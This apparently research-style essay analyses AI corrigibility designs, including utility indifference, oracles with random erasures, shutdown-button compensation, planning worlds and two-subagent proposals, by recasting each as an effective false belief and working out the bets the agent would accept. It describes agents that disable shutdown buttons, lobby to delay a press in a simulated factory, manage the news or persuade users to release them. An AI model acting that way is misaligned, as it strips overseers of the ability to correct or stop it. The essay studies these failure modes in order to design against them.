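The utilities of the four outcomes are 6, 0, 0 and 4. Multiplying each row of M by these utilities and adding up gives Mu = (6, −4), the agent's gain from preparing in each world. Multiplying each gain by the prior probability of that world gives p∗Mu = (1.2, −3.2), as before, where ∗ means entry-by-entry multiplication.

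Evidence rescales the entries in an agent's list, and the agent prepares if the rescaled entries add up to a positive number. The test in the comment is whether two agents have identical lists. This is stricter than necessary, because two agents make the same choices whenever one list is a positive multiple of the other. If the lists had to be identical, even a weight of 4 would not match a belief of 0.5.

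A belief change can imitate a goal change only if some probabilities p′ make p′∗Mu proportional to p∗Mu′, where u′ is the new utility function. Probabilities can't be negative, so this is impossible if preparing is a gain in some world under the old goals and a loss under the new ones. For the agent that wants to fail, p∗Mu′ has entries −1.2 and −3.2. For an agent with the original goals that gives the first world probability q, p′∗Mu has entries 6q and −4(1 − q), and the first can't be negative. A sufficiently convincing tip-off will make the agent with the original goals prepare, but not the agent that wants to fail.

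Two beliefs that give the same expected profit can give different ones after new evidence. A comment on *Utility functions and probabilities are entangled* overlooks this. The commenter imagines a start-up with a 10% chance of making $9 billion, and wonders why one can't adopt the more comfortable belief that it has a 90% chance of making $1 billion, since the expected profit is $0.9 billion either way. Suppose evidence then arrives that is twice as likely if the company is going to succeed. A founder with the realistic belief moves from 10% to about 18% and now expects $1.64 billion, while a founder with the comfortable belief moves from 90% to about 95% and expects $0.95 billion. To expect $1.64 billion as well, the second founder would need a probability of 164%, which is impossible.

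Suppose the alternative to the start-up is a sure $1.2 billion. Both founders turn the start-up down at first, but they choose differently after seeing the evidence. If the company is going to succeed, founding it gains the realistic founder $7.8 billion over the alternative and loses the comfortable founder $0.2 billion. The swap has reversed which option is preferred in the world where the company succeeds, and no change in probabilities can compensate for that.

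Now take the other question, whether a goal change can imitate a belief change. The agent keeps its probabilities p, and the designer wants it to act as if they were p′. The new utilities have to satisfy

Mu′ = (p′ ÷ p) ∗ Mu

where ÷ is entry-by-entry division. No sign ever needs to change, because ratios of probabilities aren't negative. The agent does have to give some probability to every world that it is supposed to act on. If it is certain that there will be no inspection, no increase in the utility of passing one will make it prepare.

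The remaining question is whether any utilities produce the required gains. According to the comment, some do if M has a right inverse, meaning that M can produce any list of gains from some set of utilities. M has n rows, one for each world, and it has a right inverse only if all n rows are independent. Each row has m entries, one for each outcome, and they add up to zero because an act that makes some outcomes likelier makes others less likely by the same total. At most m − 1 such rows can be independent, so to be sure of imitating every belief change, a designer needs at least one more outcome than there are worlds. The comment gets this the wrong way round, predicting that M will have a right inverse in most practical cases because there will be more worlds than outcomes.

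Suppose a cruder warehouse agent cares only whether the day ends in profit or loss. Preparing brings a profit if there is an inspection and a loss if there isn't, and not preparing does the opposite. There are two worlds and two outcomes. If a profit is worth d more than a loss, the list p∗Mu is 0.2d and −0.8d. The designer can change d, but the entries stay in the ratio 1 to −4, so no edit makes this agent act as if an inspection had a probability of 0.5. If the utility function also distinguishes a profit under inspection from an ordinary profit, there are three outcomes. The designer can then value an ordinary profit at 1, a loss at 0 and a profit under inspection at 4, which makes the list 0.8 and −0.8, as intended.

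Armstrong's method avoids this problem because he attaches utilities directly to the event X. A designer who can reward only outcomes has to make sure that the outcomes record whether X happened.

With that in place, a goal change can imitate any belief change that doesn't give positive probability to a state the agent has ruled out. The weight on each state s is p′(s) / p(s). The reverse holds only for goal changes that pass the test, and counting the numbers a designer can choose shows how few do. The full menu has two states with three consequences in each, so there are two gaps per state. The overall scale of the four gaps makes no difference, so a designer of goals can choose three numbers, while a designer of beliefs can choose only the probability of an inspection.

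The comment mentions that belief changes could reproduce more goal changes if some worlds were made observationally equivalent, but it doesn't work this out. In the warehouse example, one could add a world in which the inspectors come but pass unprepared warehouses and fail prepared ones, and suppose that no evidence available before the choice distinguishes this from a normal inspection. An agent with the original goals that moved all its probability of an inspection to this world would act like the agent that wants to fail. Its false belief would be about the consequences of its actions. The first inspector's report could refute that belief, but nothing in the report would give the agent that wants to fail a reason to change.

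### When acts have probabilities too

So far, we have kept acts and states separate, as Savage did. The agent has probabilities for inspections but none for its own choices. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed a theory without this division, and the mathematician Ethan Bolker supplied the theorems. *Subjective naturalism in decision theory*, a blog post, recommends their framework for agents that are part of the world they reason about, because such an agent can have beliefs about what it will do. The framework also allows a different way to trade beliefs against desires.

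The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Jeffrey's decision theory, in which an agent assigns each proposition A, such as "there is an inspection" or "I prepare", a probability P(A) and a desirability V(A). V(A) measures how welcome it would be to learn that A is true. It is the average desirability of the different ways A could come true, weighted by how likely each is given A. An act is a proposition that the agent can make true, and the agent picks the act with the highest desirability.

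Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, sets out Bolker's result on how far preferences fix these numbers. Choose four constants a, b, c and d (this c is a single number, unrelated to the c(s) of the test) and define

P′(A) = P(A) · [c · V(A) + d]

V′(A) = [a · V(A) + b] / [c · V(A) + d]

The new pair represents the same preferences as the old one if ad − bc is positive, cV(A) + d is positive for every proposition A, and cV + d equals 1 for the proposition certain to be true. Bolker also proved that only pairs of this form represent those preferences.

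Three short checks confirm that the new numbers work. P′ has to add up properly when two propositions can't both be true. It does, because P adds up in this way and so does the product P · V. The conditions on cV + d keep P′ positive and make the total 1. V′ has to be an average weighted by P′. It is, because P′ · V′ equals P · (aV + b), which also adds up. Lastly, the order has to stay the same, and a little algebra gives

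V′(A) − V′(B) = (ad − bc) · [V(A) − V(B)] / ([cV(A) + d] · [cV(B) + d])

Everything on the right apart from V(A) − V(B) is positive, so V′ ranks A above B whenever V does.

To apply this test to the warehouse example, we need the agent's probability for its own choice. Suppose that before deciding, it gives "I prepare" a probability of 0.6 and regards its choice as independent of whether an inspector comes. Its average desirability over all outcomes is then 2. If we set a = 1, b = 0, c = 1/4 and d = 1/2, then cV + d is 1 when V is 2, as required.

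| Proposition | P | V | V/4 + 1/2 | P′ | V′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepares, inspection | 0.12 | 6 | 2 | 0.24 | 3 |
| Prepares, no inspection | 0.48 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.24 | 0 |
| Does not prepare, inspection | 0.08 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.04 | 0 |
| Does not prepare, no inspection | 0.32 | 4 | 1.5 | 0.48 | 2.67 |
| **Prepares** | 0.60 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.48 | 1.50 |
| **Does not prepare** | 0.40 | 3.2 | 1.3 | 0.52 | 2.46 |

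The agent still prefers not to prepare, by 2.46 to 1.50. But the probability it assigns to an inspection has risen from 0.2 to 0.28 and now depends on what it does. That probability is 0.5 given that it prepares and 1/13 given that it doesn't. An agent that thinks its choice is unrelated to whether an inspector comes has the same preferences as one that treats its own preparations as strong evidence that an inspector is coming.

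*Probability is real and value is complex*, a blog post that credits the idea to Scott Garrabrant, draws each proposition as an arrow, with P as its horizontal coordinate and P · V as its vertical one. Some changes of a, b, c and d then rotate the whole picture. The post's example is a traveller at a fork who doesn't know which of two equally likely worlds she is in. In one, the left path leads to a golden city and the right to bandits. In the other, where less is at stake, the left path leads to a swamp and the right to a pleasant village. She goes left. After a rotation of 30 degrees she still goes left, but going left is now evidence that she is in the swamp world. The probability of the golden-city world, given that she goes left, falls from one half to about one quarter. A commenter asked how such a correlation could arise, and the reply was that it is "definitely weird" but follows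 from the axioms.

This trade differs from putting a weight on an event. A weight of 4 on an inspection multiplies the pass and the fail equally. The factor cV + d depends on how desirable each proposition is, so in the table it doubles the probability of a passed inspection and halves that of a failed one. The two methods could agree only if all possible outcomes in a given state were equally good, which would leave the agent nothing to decide in that state.

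The equivalence between a weight and a false belief, which is exact for Savage, therefore fails for Jeffrey. Suppose the agent with a weight of 4 on inspections and the agent that gives an inspection a probability of 0.5 both give "I prepare" a probability of 0.6. They choose the same acts, but they value news differently. Learning that they will ship orders all day undisturbed is worth 4 to both. Learning that there will be an inspection is worth 0.6 × 24 = 14.4 to the first agent and 0.6 × 6 = 3.6 to the second. So the first would rather learn that there will be an inspection, and the second would rather learn that it will ship orders undisturbed. Adding constants to the columns can't make them agree about every piece of news. This disagreement never shows in Savage's setup, because the agent can't choose whether there is an inspection.

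Jeffrey's theory also limits how far the probabilities can move. In the warehouse, c has to stay between −1/4 and 1/2 to keep every probability positive, so the probability of an inspection has to stay between 0.12 and 0.36, whereas a weight could move it anywhere between 0 and 1. If a proposition is exactly as desirable as the agent's overall average, its probability can't change, so heads on a coin toss that the agent doesn't care about keeps its probability of one half. Broome notes that if the agent's desirabilities have neither an upper nor a lower limit, c must be zero and the probabilities are unique.

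Within those limits, P and P′ can disagree seriously. In the table, "prepares, no inspection" starts out more probable than "does not prepare, no inspection" and ends up half as probable as it. Bolker's theorem applies to agents whose propositions can always be divided further, for instance by tossing another coin. For such agents, a disagreement like this is unavoidable if P and P′ differ at all, because, as Steele and Stefánsson (2020) point out in *Notes to Decision Theory*, any two different probability functions over such propositions must disagree about which of some pair is more likely.

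Broome reports Bolker and Jeffrey's explanation of why their theory determines an agent's beliefs and desires less fully than other theories do. Savage's agent has to rank gambles that could never exist, such as one in which a coin toss determines tomorrow's weather, while Jeffrey's agent ranks only propositions it thinks possible, with the probabilities they already have. This leaves fewer comparisons to satisfy, so more combinations of belief and desire fit, as happens when an agent has only a few acts to choose from. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two ways to restore uniqueness in Jeffrey's theory. James Joyce adds conditions on which propositions the agent finds more likely, so he doesn't derive beliefs from preferences alone. Richard Bradley uses only preferences but extends them to conditional propositions of the form "if A, then B".

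## Finding the false belief behind a safety proposal

Researchers have proposed several ways to rewrite an agent's utility function so that the agent will not resist its operators or manipulate the people who read its answers. We can use the same procedure to find the false belief behind each proposal. First, we write down the new utility function and work out the expected utility of an act. Then we drop any term that is the same for every act, and divide by any positive factor that is the same for every act. If what remains is the expected value of the old utility under some set of probabilities, those probabilities are the effective belief.

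These agents usually act more than once and learn between actions. Some can also influence the event, and then the effective belief may differ from one action to the next.

### A constant reward if the event occurs

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, studied agents that take a series of actions and then get a reward that depends on everything they saw and did. They call an event *unriggable* if, at every point, its probability is the same whatever the agent does from then on. Suppose Z is unriggable and R is the original reward. The designer replaces R with a constant c in every case where Z occurs:

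R′ = c if Z occurs, and R otherwise

Let h stand for what the agent has seen and done so far, and let π be a policy, which is a rule for choosing every later action. The expected reward is

E[R′ | h, π] = c · P(Z | h) + P(¬Z | h) · E[R | ¬Z, h, π]

Because Z is unriggable, neither probability on the right depends on the policy. The first term and the factor multiplying the last expectation are therefore the same for every policy. The agent picks the policy with the highest E[R | ¬Z, h, π], whatever the value of c. An agent with the original reward would make the same choice if it were certain that Z would not happen. This result is Armstrong and O'Rourke's Theorem 13, the general form of effective disbelief.

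The theorem does not cover an agent that has become certain of Z. Every policy is worth c to such an agent, so it has no reason to prefer one to another.

Armstrong and O'Rourke's example is a robot that hands out "18 and over" wristbands at the door of a concert and later serves drinks. Half the people who arrive are adults, and appearance correctly indicates whether someone is an adult two-thirds of the time. The robot can give someone a wristband, refuse one, or ask for identification, which reduces its reward by 1. A human then checks 1% of people at random, corrects any mistake and deducts 1 from the robot's reward for it. At the bar, the robot gains 1 for serving someone with a wristband and loses 1 for serving someone without one.

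This robot gives everyone a wristband to sell more drinks. It earns 0.99 per person that way, compared with about 0.50 if it gives wristbands only to people who look like adults. If the designer makes the whole reward zero unless the human checks, then by Theorem 13 the robot will act as if the human always checks. The table shows what the original reward would be worth for someone who looks under 18.

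| Action at the door | If the chance of a check is 1% | If a check is certain |
|---|---|---|
| Give a wristband | 0.99 | −0.33 |
| Refuse a wristband | 0 | 0 |
| Ask for identification | −0.67 | −0.67 |

The robot now refuses, because giving a teenager a wristband would bring a fine and no sale. For someone who looks like an adult, giving a wristband is worth 0.33 and refusing is worth 0, so the robot gives one. It behaves as its designers wanted while still believing that the human checks only one person in a hundred.

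Armstrong and O'Rourke also describe a version in which only the drinks reward depends on a human check. Asking for identification still costs the robot 1 whether or not the human checks. This edit fails the test from the previous section because, when nobody checks, it multiplies the gap between selling a drink and not selling one by zero but leaves the gap between asking for identification and not asking unchanged. No single false belief can have both effects. The robot still makes the same choices under either version, because asking for identification is never worth the cost.

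### Unread answers and false miracles

An *oracle* is an AI system that can only answer questions. It can still affect the world through its answers, for example by making a prediction that comes true because people act on it, or by persuading its users to release it. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) proposed an oracle whose answer is occasionally hidden from everyone, at random. They call this an erasure, E.

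When an erasure happens, an automated system waits to find out the true value F of the quantity in the question. It then gives the oracle's answer o a score S(F, o). A suitable score is −(F − o)², which has its highest expected value when o is the mean of F. When there is no erasure, the oracle shuts down with a reward of zero before anyone reads its answer. The expected reward is therefore

P(E) · E[S(F, o) | E]

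The oracle cannot influence P(E), so it gives its best estimate of what will happen if nobody reads the answer. This is Theorem 13 again, where Z is "somebody reads the answer" and c is zero.

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the design on a small neural network that had to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. If the public saw a prediction, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60% of the prediction. A company that would have made 6 therefore made 7.8 if the public saw a prediction of 6. An oracle with the goal of being right after people read its answer would have predicted 10.5, since 70% of 6 plus 60% of 10.5 is 10.5. The network learned to predict profits without error when nobody saw its answers but remained wrong about profits after a public prediction, as one would expect from a forecaster that believed nobody would read its predictions.

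*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) represents this design with two copies of the world, the actual one and another in which nobody reads the answer. The reward depends only on the second copy, so the oracle gains nothing by influencing the actual world.

The oracle's effective belief is false only about the erasure and what follows from it. The oracle still correctly predicts what its users would do without an answer. If they would ask another oracle the same question and read its reply, the first oracle will describe a world in which they have read that reply. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore warn users not to repeat a question after an erasure. Similarly, asking whether a medical treatment works is useful only if someone will try the treatment when the answer is erased.

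An agent with a constant reward for Z has nothing at stake once it sees that Z has happened. Armstrong's "false thermodynamic miracles" avoid this. Suppose a designer is about to turn on a machine and wants an AI to act as if the machine will stay off. The designer sends a code of 100 binary digits down a wire that runs through a noisy gas, and only that exact code starts the machine. There is a minute probability ε that the random motion of the gas will wipe out the signal and put random digits in its place. The designer leaves the AI's utility u unchanged for worlds where that happens and sets it to a constant c everywhere else. The expected utility of an act a is

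(1 − ε) · c + ε · E[u | noise replaces the signal; a]

The AI cannot affect ε, so it acts as if it were certain that noise had replaced the signal. Random digits have a 2⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of matching the code, so the AI also acts as if the machine will almost certainly stay off, though it knows the machine will almost certainly start.

When the machine does start, the AI can still act sensibly. It then cares only about worlds in which the noise happened to produce the same 100 digits the designer sent, and it plans for those.

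### Compensation for a shutdown button

The constant rewards above work only if the agent cannot influence the event. A shutdown button is harder to handle, because a capable agent could disable it or talk people out of pressing it. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) applied utility indifference to this problem. The agent in the paper takes an action a, observes whether anyone has pressed the button, and then takes another action. It has one utility function, U_N, for normal operation and another, U_S, that rewards shutting down.

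If the designers simply switch from U_N to U_S when someone presses the button, the agent has a reason to interfere. It will pay to prevent a press if it expects less from U_S, and to provoke one if it expects more. Soares and colleagues therefore add a correction f(a) to the shutdown utility:

U = U_N if nobody presses the button

U = U_S + f(a) if somebody does

f(a) = E[U_N | no press; a] − E[U_S | press; a]

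The letter after the semicolon is the agent's first action. The first part of the correction adds the utility the agent would have expected if nobody had pressed the button, and the second part subtracts the utility it expects from U_S.

Once someone has pressed the button, f(a) is a fixed number, since the first action is in the past. The agent then maximises U_S and shuts down, which is Theorem 3 of the paper. To see how it chooses its first action, let r be the probability of a press given a. Then

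E[U; a] = (1 − r) · E[U_N | no press; a] + r · (E[U_S | press; a] + f(a))

Putting in the formula for f(a) cancels the two U_S terms and leaves

E[U; a] = (1 − r) · E[U_N | no press; a] + r · E[U_N | no press; a] = E[U_N | no press; a]

The probability of a press has dropped out. Of any two first actions, the agent therefore prefers the one with more normal utility given no press, whatever either does to the chance of a press (Theorem 4). This is how an agent with only the normal goals would choose if it were certain that nobody would press the button (Theorem 5). The effective belief about any observation o is

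q(o; a) = p(o | no press; a)

The agent can affect what q contains, because its actions can change what else would be true if nobody pressed the button. This gives it an incentive to manage the news.

Even an agent that does none of this can end up acting on false beliefs about other things. Suppose the chance of a warehouse inspection is now 0.5, so the original agent prepares, by 3 to 2. The manager presses the stop button 80% of the time if an inspector comes, and never presses it otherwise. The agent's preparations don't affect the chance that the manager presses it. An agent that assumes nobody will press the button should conclude that an inspector probably isn't coming. Its effective probability of an inspection is 0.1 / 0.6, or one in six, so it does not prepare.

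### Moving the compensation to a random fault

Armstrong had originally tied the compensation to a random event, such as a quantum measurement that decides whether the explosives go off. To see what this would mean for a button, suppose that a random fault occasionally blocks the signal from the button, and that the agent switches to U_S only if someone presses the button and the signal gets through. The new utility is

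U = U_N if nobody presses the button or the fault blocks the signal

U = U_S + g(a) if somebody presses it and the signal gets through

g(a) = E[U_N | press, blocked; a] − E[U_S | press, received; a]

Fallenstein, who had suggested reading indifference as a shift in probabilities, worked out the shift for this case. After a press, the agent expects E[U_N | press, blocked; a] if the fault occurs, by definition. It expects the same amount if the signal gets through, because the U_S terms cancel as before. So

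E[U; a] = (1 − r) · E[U_N | no press; a] + r · E[U_N | press, blocked; a]

This is the expected value of U_N under the distribution

q(o; a) = (1 − r) · p(o | no press; a) + r · p(o | press, blocked; a)

The probability of a press keeps its true value, but all the probability of "pressed and received" moves to "pressed but blocked". The agent therefore acts as if the signal will fail whenever someone presses the button. The table shows both designs in the warehouse, where a fault blocks 1% of signals.

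| | True probability | If the compensation depends on the press | If it depends on the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| No press, no inspection | 0.5 | 0.833 | 0.5 |
| No press, inspection | 0.1 | 0.167 | 0.1 |
| Press, inspection, signal received | 0.396 | 0 | 0 |
| Press, inspection, signal blocked | 0.004 | 0 | 0.4 |
| **Inspection in total** | 0.5 | 0.167 | 0.5 |
| **Value of preparing** | 3 | 1 | 3 |
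| **Value of not preparing** | 2 | 3.33 | 2 |

When the compensation is tied to the fault, the agent prepares for the inspection as the original agent would. But it is still badly wrong about the fault, so anyone who knew this could offer it a bet that the agent would be foolish to take.

The agent's other beliefs stay accurate only if the fault is unrelated to anything else that matters. If thunderstorms caused the faults, the agent would act as if a thunderstorm accompanied every press. This is one reason to use something like a quantum measurement, and Armstrong gives two more. The probability of a quantum event stays constant, and the agent can't discover in advance that one of the outcomes is impossible. If the agent did discover this, it would have to average utility over worlds with zero total probability, which means dividing zero by zero. The design that depends on the press has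 this problem whenever an action makes a press certain, because E[U_N | no press; a] is then undefined.

An agent that makes many observations needs a separate correction for everything it might learn before the event. *Utility vs Probability* gives the example of a coin toss on which someone the agent dislikes may have placed a bet. One constant could make the agent indifferent between heads and tails on average, but if the agent found out about the bet, it would want that person to lose. The corrections also depend on the agent's probabilities. A designer can multiply the utilities in a column by 4 without knowing what the agent believes, but needs to know this to calculate f(a).

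### Compensation at the moment of the change

The corrections so far use averages that the agent calculates when it chooses its first action. A designer can instead wait until the change happens and compensate the agent for what it stands to lose at that point. Armstrong and O'Rourke do this for an agent that should maximise R up to a time t and R′ afterwards. Let h′ be the agent's history just after the change. It then receives a one-off payment of

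C = V\*(R, h′) − V(R′, h′)

where V\*(R, h′) is the most R it could have expected from that point on, and V(R′, h′) is the amount of R′ it now expects to get. Before the change, its expected total is

E[R′] + E[V\*(R, h′)] − E[R′] = E[V\*(R, h′)]

because the average of V(R′, h′) over all the histories it might have is just its present expectation of R′. Up to time t, the agent therefore tries to reach the position from which a maximiser of R would do best. After t, the payment is in the past and the agent maximises R′. This is Theorem 17.

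The average over h′ uses the true probabilities. The agent correctly predicts everything up to and including the change, but it acts as if the change will not affect its later behaviour. With a payment like this attached to the warehouse stop button, the agent would expect the manager to press the button 40% of the time and would still give an inspection a probability of 0.5.

*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2020) adapted the idea to a button that people might press at any time and tested it in a simulated car factory. In each step, the agent can build ten petrol cars, worth 2 each, or ten electric cars, worth 1 each. After six steps, people press the button, which makes each new petrol car worth −2. The agent can give up one petrol car in a step to lobby for an earlier or later press.

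Without compensation, the agent lobbied for a delay whenever lobbying had any effect. Holtman could stop this by making electric cars worth exactly 2 after the press, the same as petrol cars had earned before it. At 1.5 the agent lobbied for a later press, and at 2.5 for an earlier one. At all five levels of lobbying power shown, an agent that calculated its own compensation at the moment of the press built petrol cars for six steps and electric cars from then on.

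Holtman warns that it is "not completely accurate" to say such an agent believes nobody will ever press the button. The agent's calculations include an exact prediction of when people will press it, and in some unusual cases this prediction affects what the agent does. It is more accurate to say the agent acts as if it believes a press will not change its goals, since that belief is compatible with predicting the press.

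Holtman's later paper, *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021), builds in the false belief directly. The agent chooses its actions using a "planning world", a deliberately inaccurate model of the real world. In one design, people can use an input terminal to replace the agent's reward function. Suppose the agent can either make 10 paperclips or use the terminal to give itself a reward function that returns 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. An agent with an accurate model would use the terminal. In Holtman's planning world, the current reward function scores all future results regardless of the terminal's input, so the agent makes paperclips.

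Holtman had earlier designed an agent for the same purpose by adding a compensation term to its reward, and writes that the two designs produce "exactly the same compute core behavior". Giving the agent a false model of the world is therefore equivalent here to changing its reward. Holtman considers the planning world easier to understand because its safety properties are visible in a diagram of the model, whereas the compensation term required dense proofs.

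Holtman applies the same method to a stop button by leaving its effect out of the planning world. In another design, the planning world ends after N steps, which has the same effect as telling the agent to ignore all rewards more than N steps away. No single false belief explains this agent's behaviour over time, because at every step it acts as if the end were still N steps away.

### Two subagents with opposite beliefs

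*A Shutdown Problem Proposal*, a blog post by John Wentworth and David Lorell, divides the agent into two subagents. One pursues the normal utility U_N and plans as if something outside the world had set the button to "unpressed". The other pursues U_S and plans as if something outside the world had set the button to "pressed". Both must agree on each action, otherwise the agent takes a default action.

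Setting the button's state from outside is different from learning what it is. Wentworth and Lorell write do(unpressed) for setting it to unpressed, a notation from the study of causation. The model leaves everything that leads up to the button unchanged but cuts the link to the button. In the warehouse example, learning that nobody will press the button reduces the probability of an inspection from 1/2 to 1/6. Under do(unpressed) it stays at 1/2, because the model no longer treats the manager's response to an inspector as affecting the button. When a reader asked whether the design shared the news-managing problem of the 2015 version, the reply was that setting the button's state, rather than learning it, avoids the problem.

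Each subagent is certain that the other is wrong about the button. Wentworth and Lorell expect them to bet all their influence on whether somebody presses it. The U_N subagent would take full control if nobody does, and the U_S subagent would take control if somebody does. Until the button's state is known, each can veto anything it considers worse than the default action. This should stop the agent from building a machine that ignores shutdown commands, because the U_S subagent would veto it.

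It is possible to find a single effective belief for the pair. Suppose the subagents can settle disagreements by lottery, and that they reach a bargain that neither could improve for itself without making the other worse off. Their joint plan then maximises

w · E[U_N | do(unpressed); a] + (1 − w) · E[U_S | do(pressed); a]

for some weight w between 0 and 1. This is the expected utility of an agent that values U_N if nobody presses the button and U_S if somebody does, with no compensation. It gives a press a probability of 1 − w, and until it sees the button, neither its own actions nor any evidence can change this number. A reply in the discussion of the post makes a similar point, that the combined agent's probability for the button mostly reflects the subagents' bargaining power.

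The result depends on what the subagents consider acceptable. If doing nothing is the default and the U_S subagent can't do better, it will veto everything. Another commenter imagined an investment that loses 1 unit of utility now and gains 10 in every later step. Because the U_S subagent is certain that shutdown is coming, it would count only the loss and veto the investment. The reply was that an action that lowers U_N need not lower U_S. That is true, but the designer must still find a shutdown utility function under which the subagent will accept useful long-term work. Wentworth and Lorell are least confident that the agent will leave the button alone, because outsiders who don't share the subagents' assumptions might offer them deals that depend on the button.

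They also extend the design to many time steps, with one subagent for each time at which someone might first press the button. A proposal published in 2025 gets a similar result with a single agent. Its designers would train the agent to have preferences only between courses of events of the same length, so that it maximises expected utility while ignoring how probable each length is. If fixed weights w(l) take the place of those probabilities, the agent maximises

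Σ w(l) · E[u | length l; a]

and acts as if the chance of running for each length of time were w(l) whatever it did. Unlike the subagents, this agent learns from the supposed length in the ordinary way. If short runs usually mean that an inspector has come, it will plan for an inspector when it considers a short run.

The table below gives the effective belief for each proposal and the assumptions behind it.

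| Proposal | Modified quantity | Effective belief | Required assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant reward | c if Z occurs, R otherwise | Z is impossible | The agent can't influence Z and isn't certain of it |
| Oracle with erasures | A score if nobody reads the answer, 0 otherwise | Nobody will read the answer | Erasures are random, and the scoring system is secure |
| False miracle | u if noise replaces the signal, c otherwise | Noise has replaced the signal | The agent can't affect the noise and gives it some probability |
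| Compensation tied to the press | U_N, or U_S + f(a) after a press | Nobody will press the button | No action makes a press certain or impossible |
| Compensation tied to a fault | U_N, or U_S + g(a) if the signal gets through | A fault will block the signal after any press | The fault is random, independent of everything else and outside the agent's influence |
| Payment at the moment of change | R′ + C | The change will not affect what the agent pursues | The agent can calculate what it would have achieved under each goal |
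| Planning world with an input terminal | The current reward function scores all future results | Later inputs will not change the scoring | The rest of the model is accurate |
| Two subagents | U_N under do(unpressed), U_S under do(pressed) | A press has a fixed probability, set by bargaining | The subagents reach an efficient bargain |
| Preferences only within each length of run | Expected utility for each length, with fixed weights | Nothing the agent does affects how long it runs | Every option gives some probability to each length that has a weight |

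## Predicting the bets the changed agent will accept

An agent bets at the odds of its effective belief. Once we know that belief, we can predict which bets the agent will accept, the most it will pay for them, and how much money it will lose on average.

Take the warehouse agent with a weight of 4 on an inspection. A trader offers it a ticket that pays $1 if an inspector comes, for c dollars up front. Let a dollar be worth 1 to the agent on an ordinary day, and therefore 4 on an inspection day. If the inspector comes, the agent is 1 − c dollars better off, which is worth 4(1 − c) to it. Otherwise it has lost c. Its expected gain is

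0.2 × 4(1 − c) − 0.8 × c = 0.8 − 1.6c

This is positive when the price is below $0.50, which matches the agent's effective belief of 0.5. The original agent would have paid at most $0.20.

At $0.45 the changed agent buys the ticket and expects to gain 0.08 on its own scale. But the ticket pays out only one time in five, so the agent loses $0.25 on average. The agent can calculate this loss itself, because it still puts the chance of an inspection at 0.2.

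The agent also turns down good bets. A ticket that pays $1 if no inspector comes is worth $0.80 on average, but the agent won't pay more than $0.50 for one and would sell one for $0.55.

For bets with more than two results, let b(s) be the amount the agent wins or loses in state s. It accepts the bet when

Σ q(s) · b(s) > 0

where q is the effective belief. This rule assumes that the weight applies to the money in the bet as well as to everything else, that the agent can't influence the event, and that the stakes are small enough for every dollar to be worth the same.

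When the stakes are larger, risk aversion limits how much the agent buys. Suppose its utility for money is the logarithm of its wealth, it has $1,000, and inspection tickets cost $0.20, which equals their average payout. With its original goals it would buy none, because they add risk with no expected profit. With a weight of 4, it spends $375 on tickets and has an 80% chance of losing that $375.

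The most an agent can lose on average by buying a $1 ticket is the difference between its effective belief and the true probability, here $0.30. For a weight k greater than 1, that difference is never more than

(√k − 1) / (√k + 1)

A weight of 4 therefore costs the agent at most a third of a dollar per ticket. The cost is greatest when the event has a probability of 1/3, because the agent then bets as if the probability were 2/3. With a weight of 100, the maximum cost is about $0.82 per ticket.

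### Sure losses

A *Dutch book* is a set of bets that together lose money whatever happens. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* explains that de Finetti called a person's degrees of belief coherent if betting at the matching odds did not leave the person open to a Dutch book. The changed warehouse agent bets at odds that don't match its beliefs, but it is not open to a Dutch book because the odds themselves are coherent.

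Every bet the agent accepts has a positive average payoff under its effective belief, so any combination of those bets does too. The agent must therefore make money in at least one state. That state must have had a positive probability before weighting, because no weight can make a zero probability positive. In the warehouse, the agent pays less than $0.50 for either ticket, so a trader who sells it both collects less than the $1 that one of them is sure to pay.

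Nor can a trader get round this by waiting for news between one bet and the next, as long as the weight stays the same, because the agent's effective belief responds to evidence just as a real belief would. The protection fails if the designer removes the weight. A trader could sell the agent an inspection ticket for $0.45, wait until the designer restores the original goals, and buy the ticket back for $0.25. The agent would then have lost $0.20 whether or not an inspector came. (If it had foreseen all this, it would have refused the first trade.)

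A trader can also profit without risk by dealing with two parties at once. Suppose the agent has an overseer who works for the same company, has the original goals and knows that the chance of an inspection is 0.2. The overseer will pay up to $0.80 for a ticket that pays $1 if no inspector comes. The trader sells that ticket to the overseer for $0.75 and the inspection ticket to the agent for $0.45.

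| | Inspector comes | No inspector |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | +$0.55 | −$0.45 |
| Overseer | −$0.75 | +$0.25 |
| **Company in total** | **−$0.20** | **−$0.20** |
| **Trader** | **+$0.20** | **+$0.20** |

The trader collects $1.20 and pays out $1. Both buyers expect to gain, the overseer by $0.05 and the agent on its own scale. At the highest prices the two would accept, the trader would make almost $0.30 on each pair of tickets, which is the difference between the effective belief and the true probability. The trader only needs to notice that two parts of one company quote different prices, not to know how likely an inspection is or that anyone has edited the agent.

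The company could prevent this by adding up the agent's and the overseer's positions before either trades. Checking each trade separately against the trader's goals would not help.

### Bets at any odds

The losses have no such limit when the weight on a state is zero. Armstrong and O'Rourke illustrate effective disbelief with two agents betting on a coin. One is certain that the coin will land tails. The other isn't, but its reward is constant whenever the coin lands heads. Both will bet on tails at any odds, the second because losing the bet doesn't reduce its reward. If the coin is fair, either agent would risk a million dollars to win a cent, and lose almost half a million on average.

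The shutdown agent from the 2015 *Corrigibility* paper, whose compensation depends on whether anybody presses the button, has the same weakness. The blog post *An Impossibility Proof Relevant to the Shutdown Problem and Corrigibility* describes such an agent with the goal of having as many paperclips as possible in a year's time. Someone offers it a bet that creates one paperclip if nobody presses the button and destroys a million if somebody does. The agent accepts, however likely a press is. If the chance of a press were 40%, as in the warehouse, it would lose about 400,000 paperclips on average.

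In the post's example, the bet stays in a sealed container until day 364, long after anyone might press the button, so the agent can't be accepting the bet to influence whether someone presses it. The post also proves that sensible betting of this kind conflicts with a form of indifference to shutdown.

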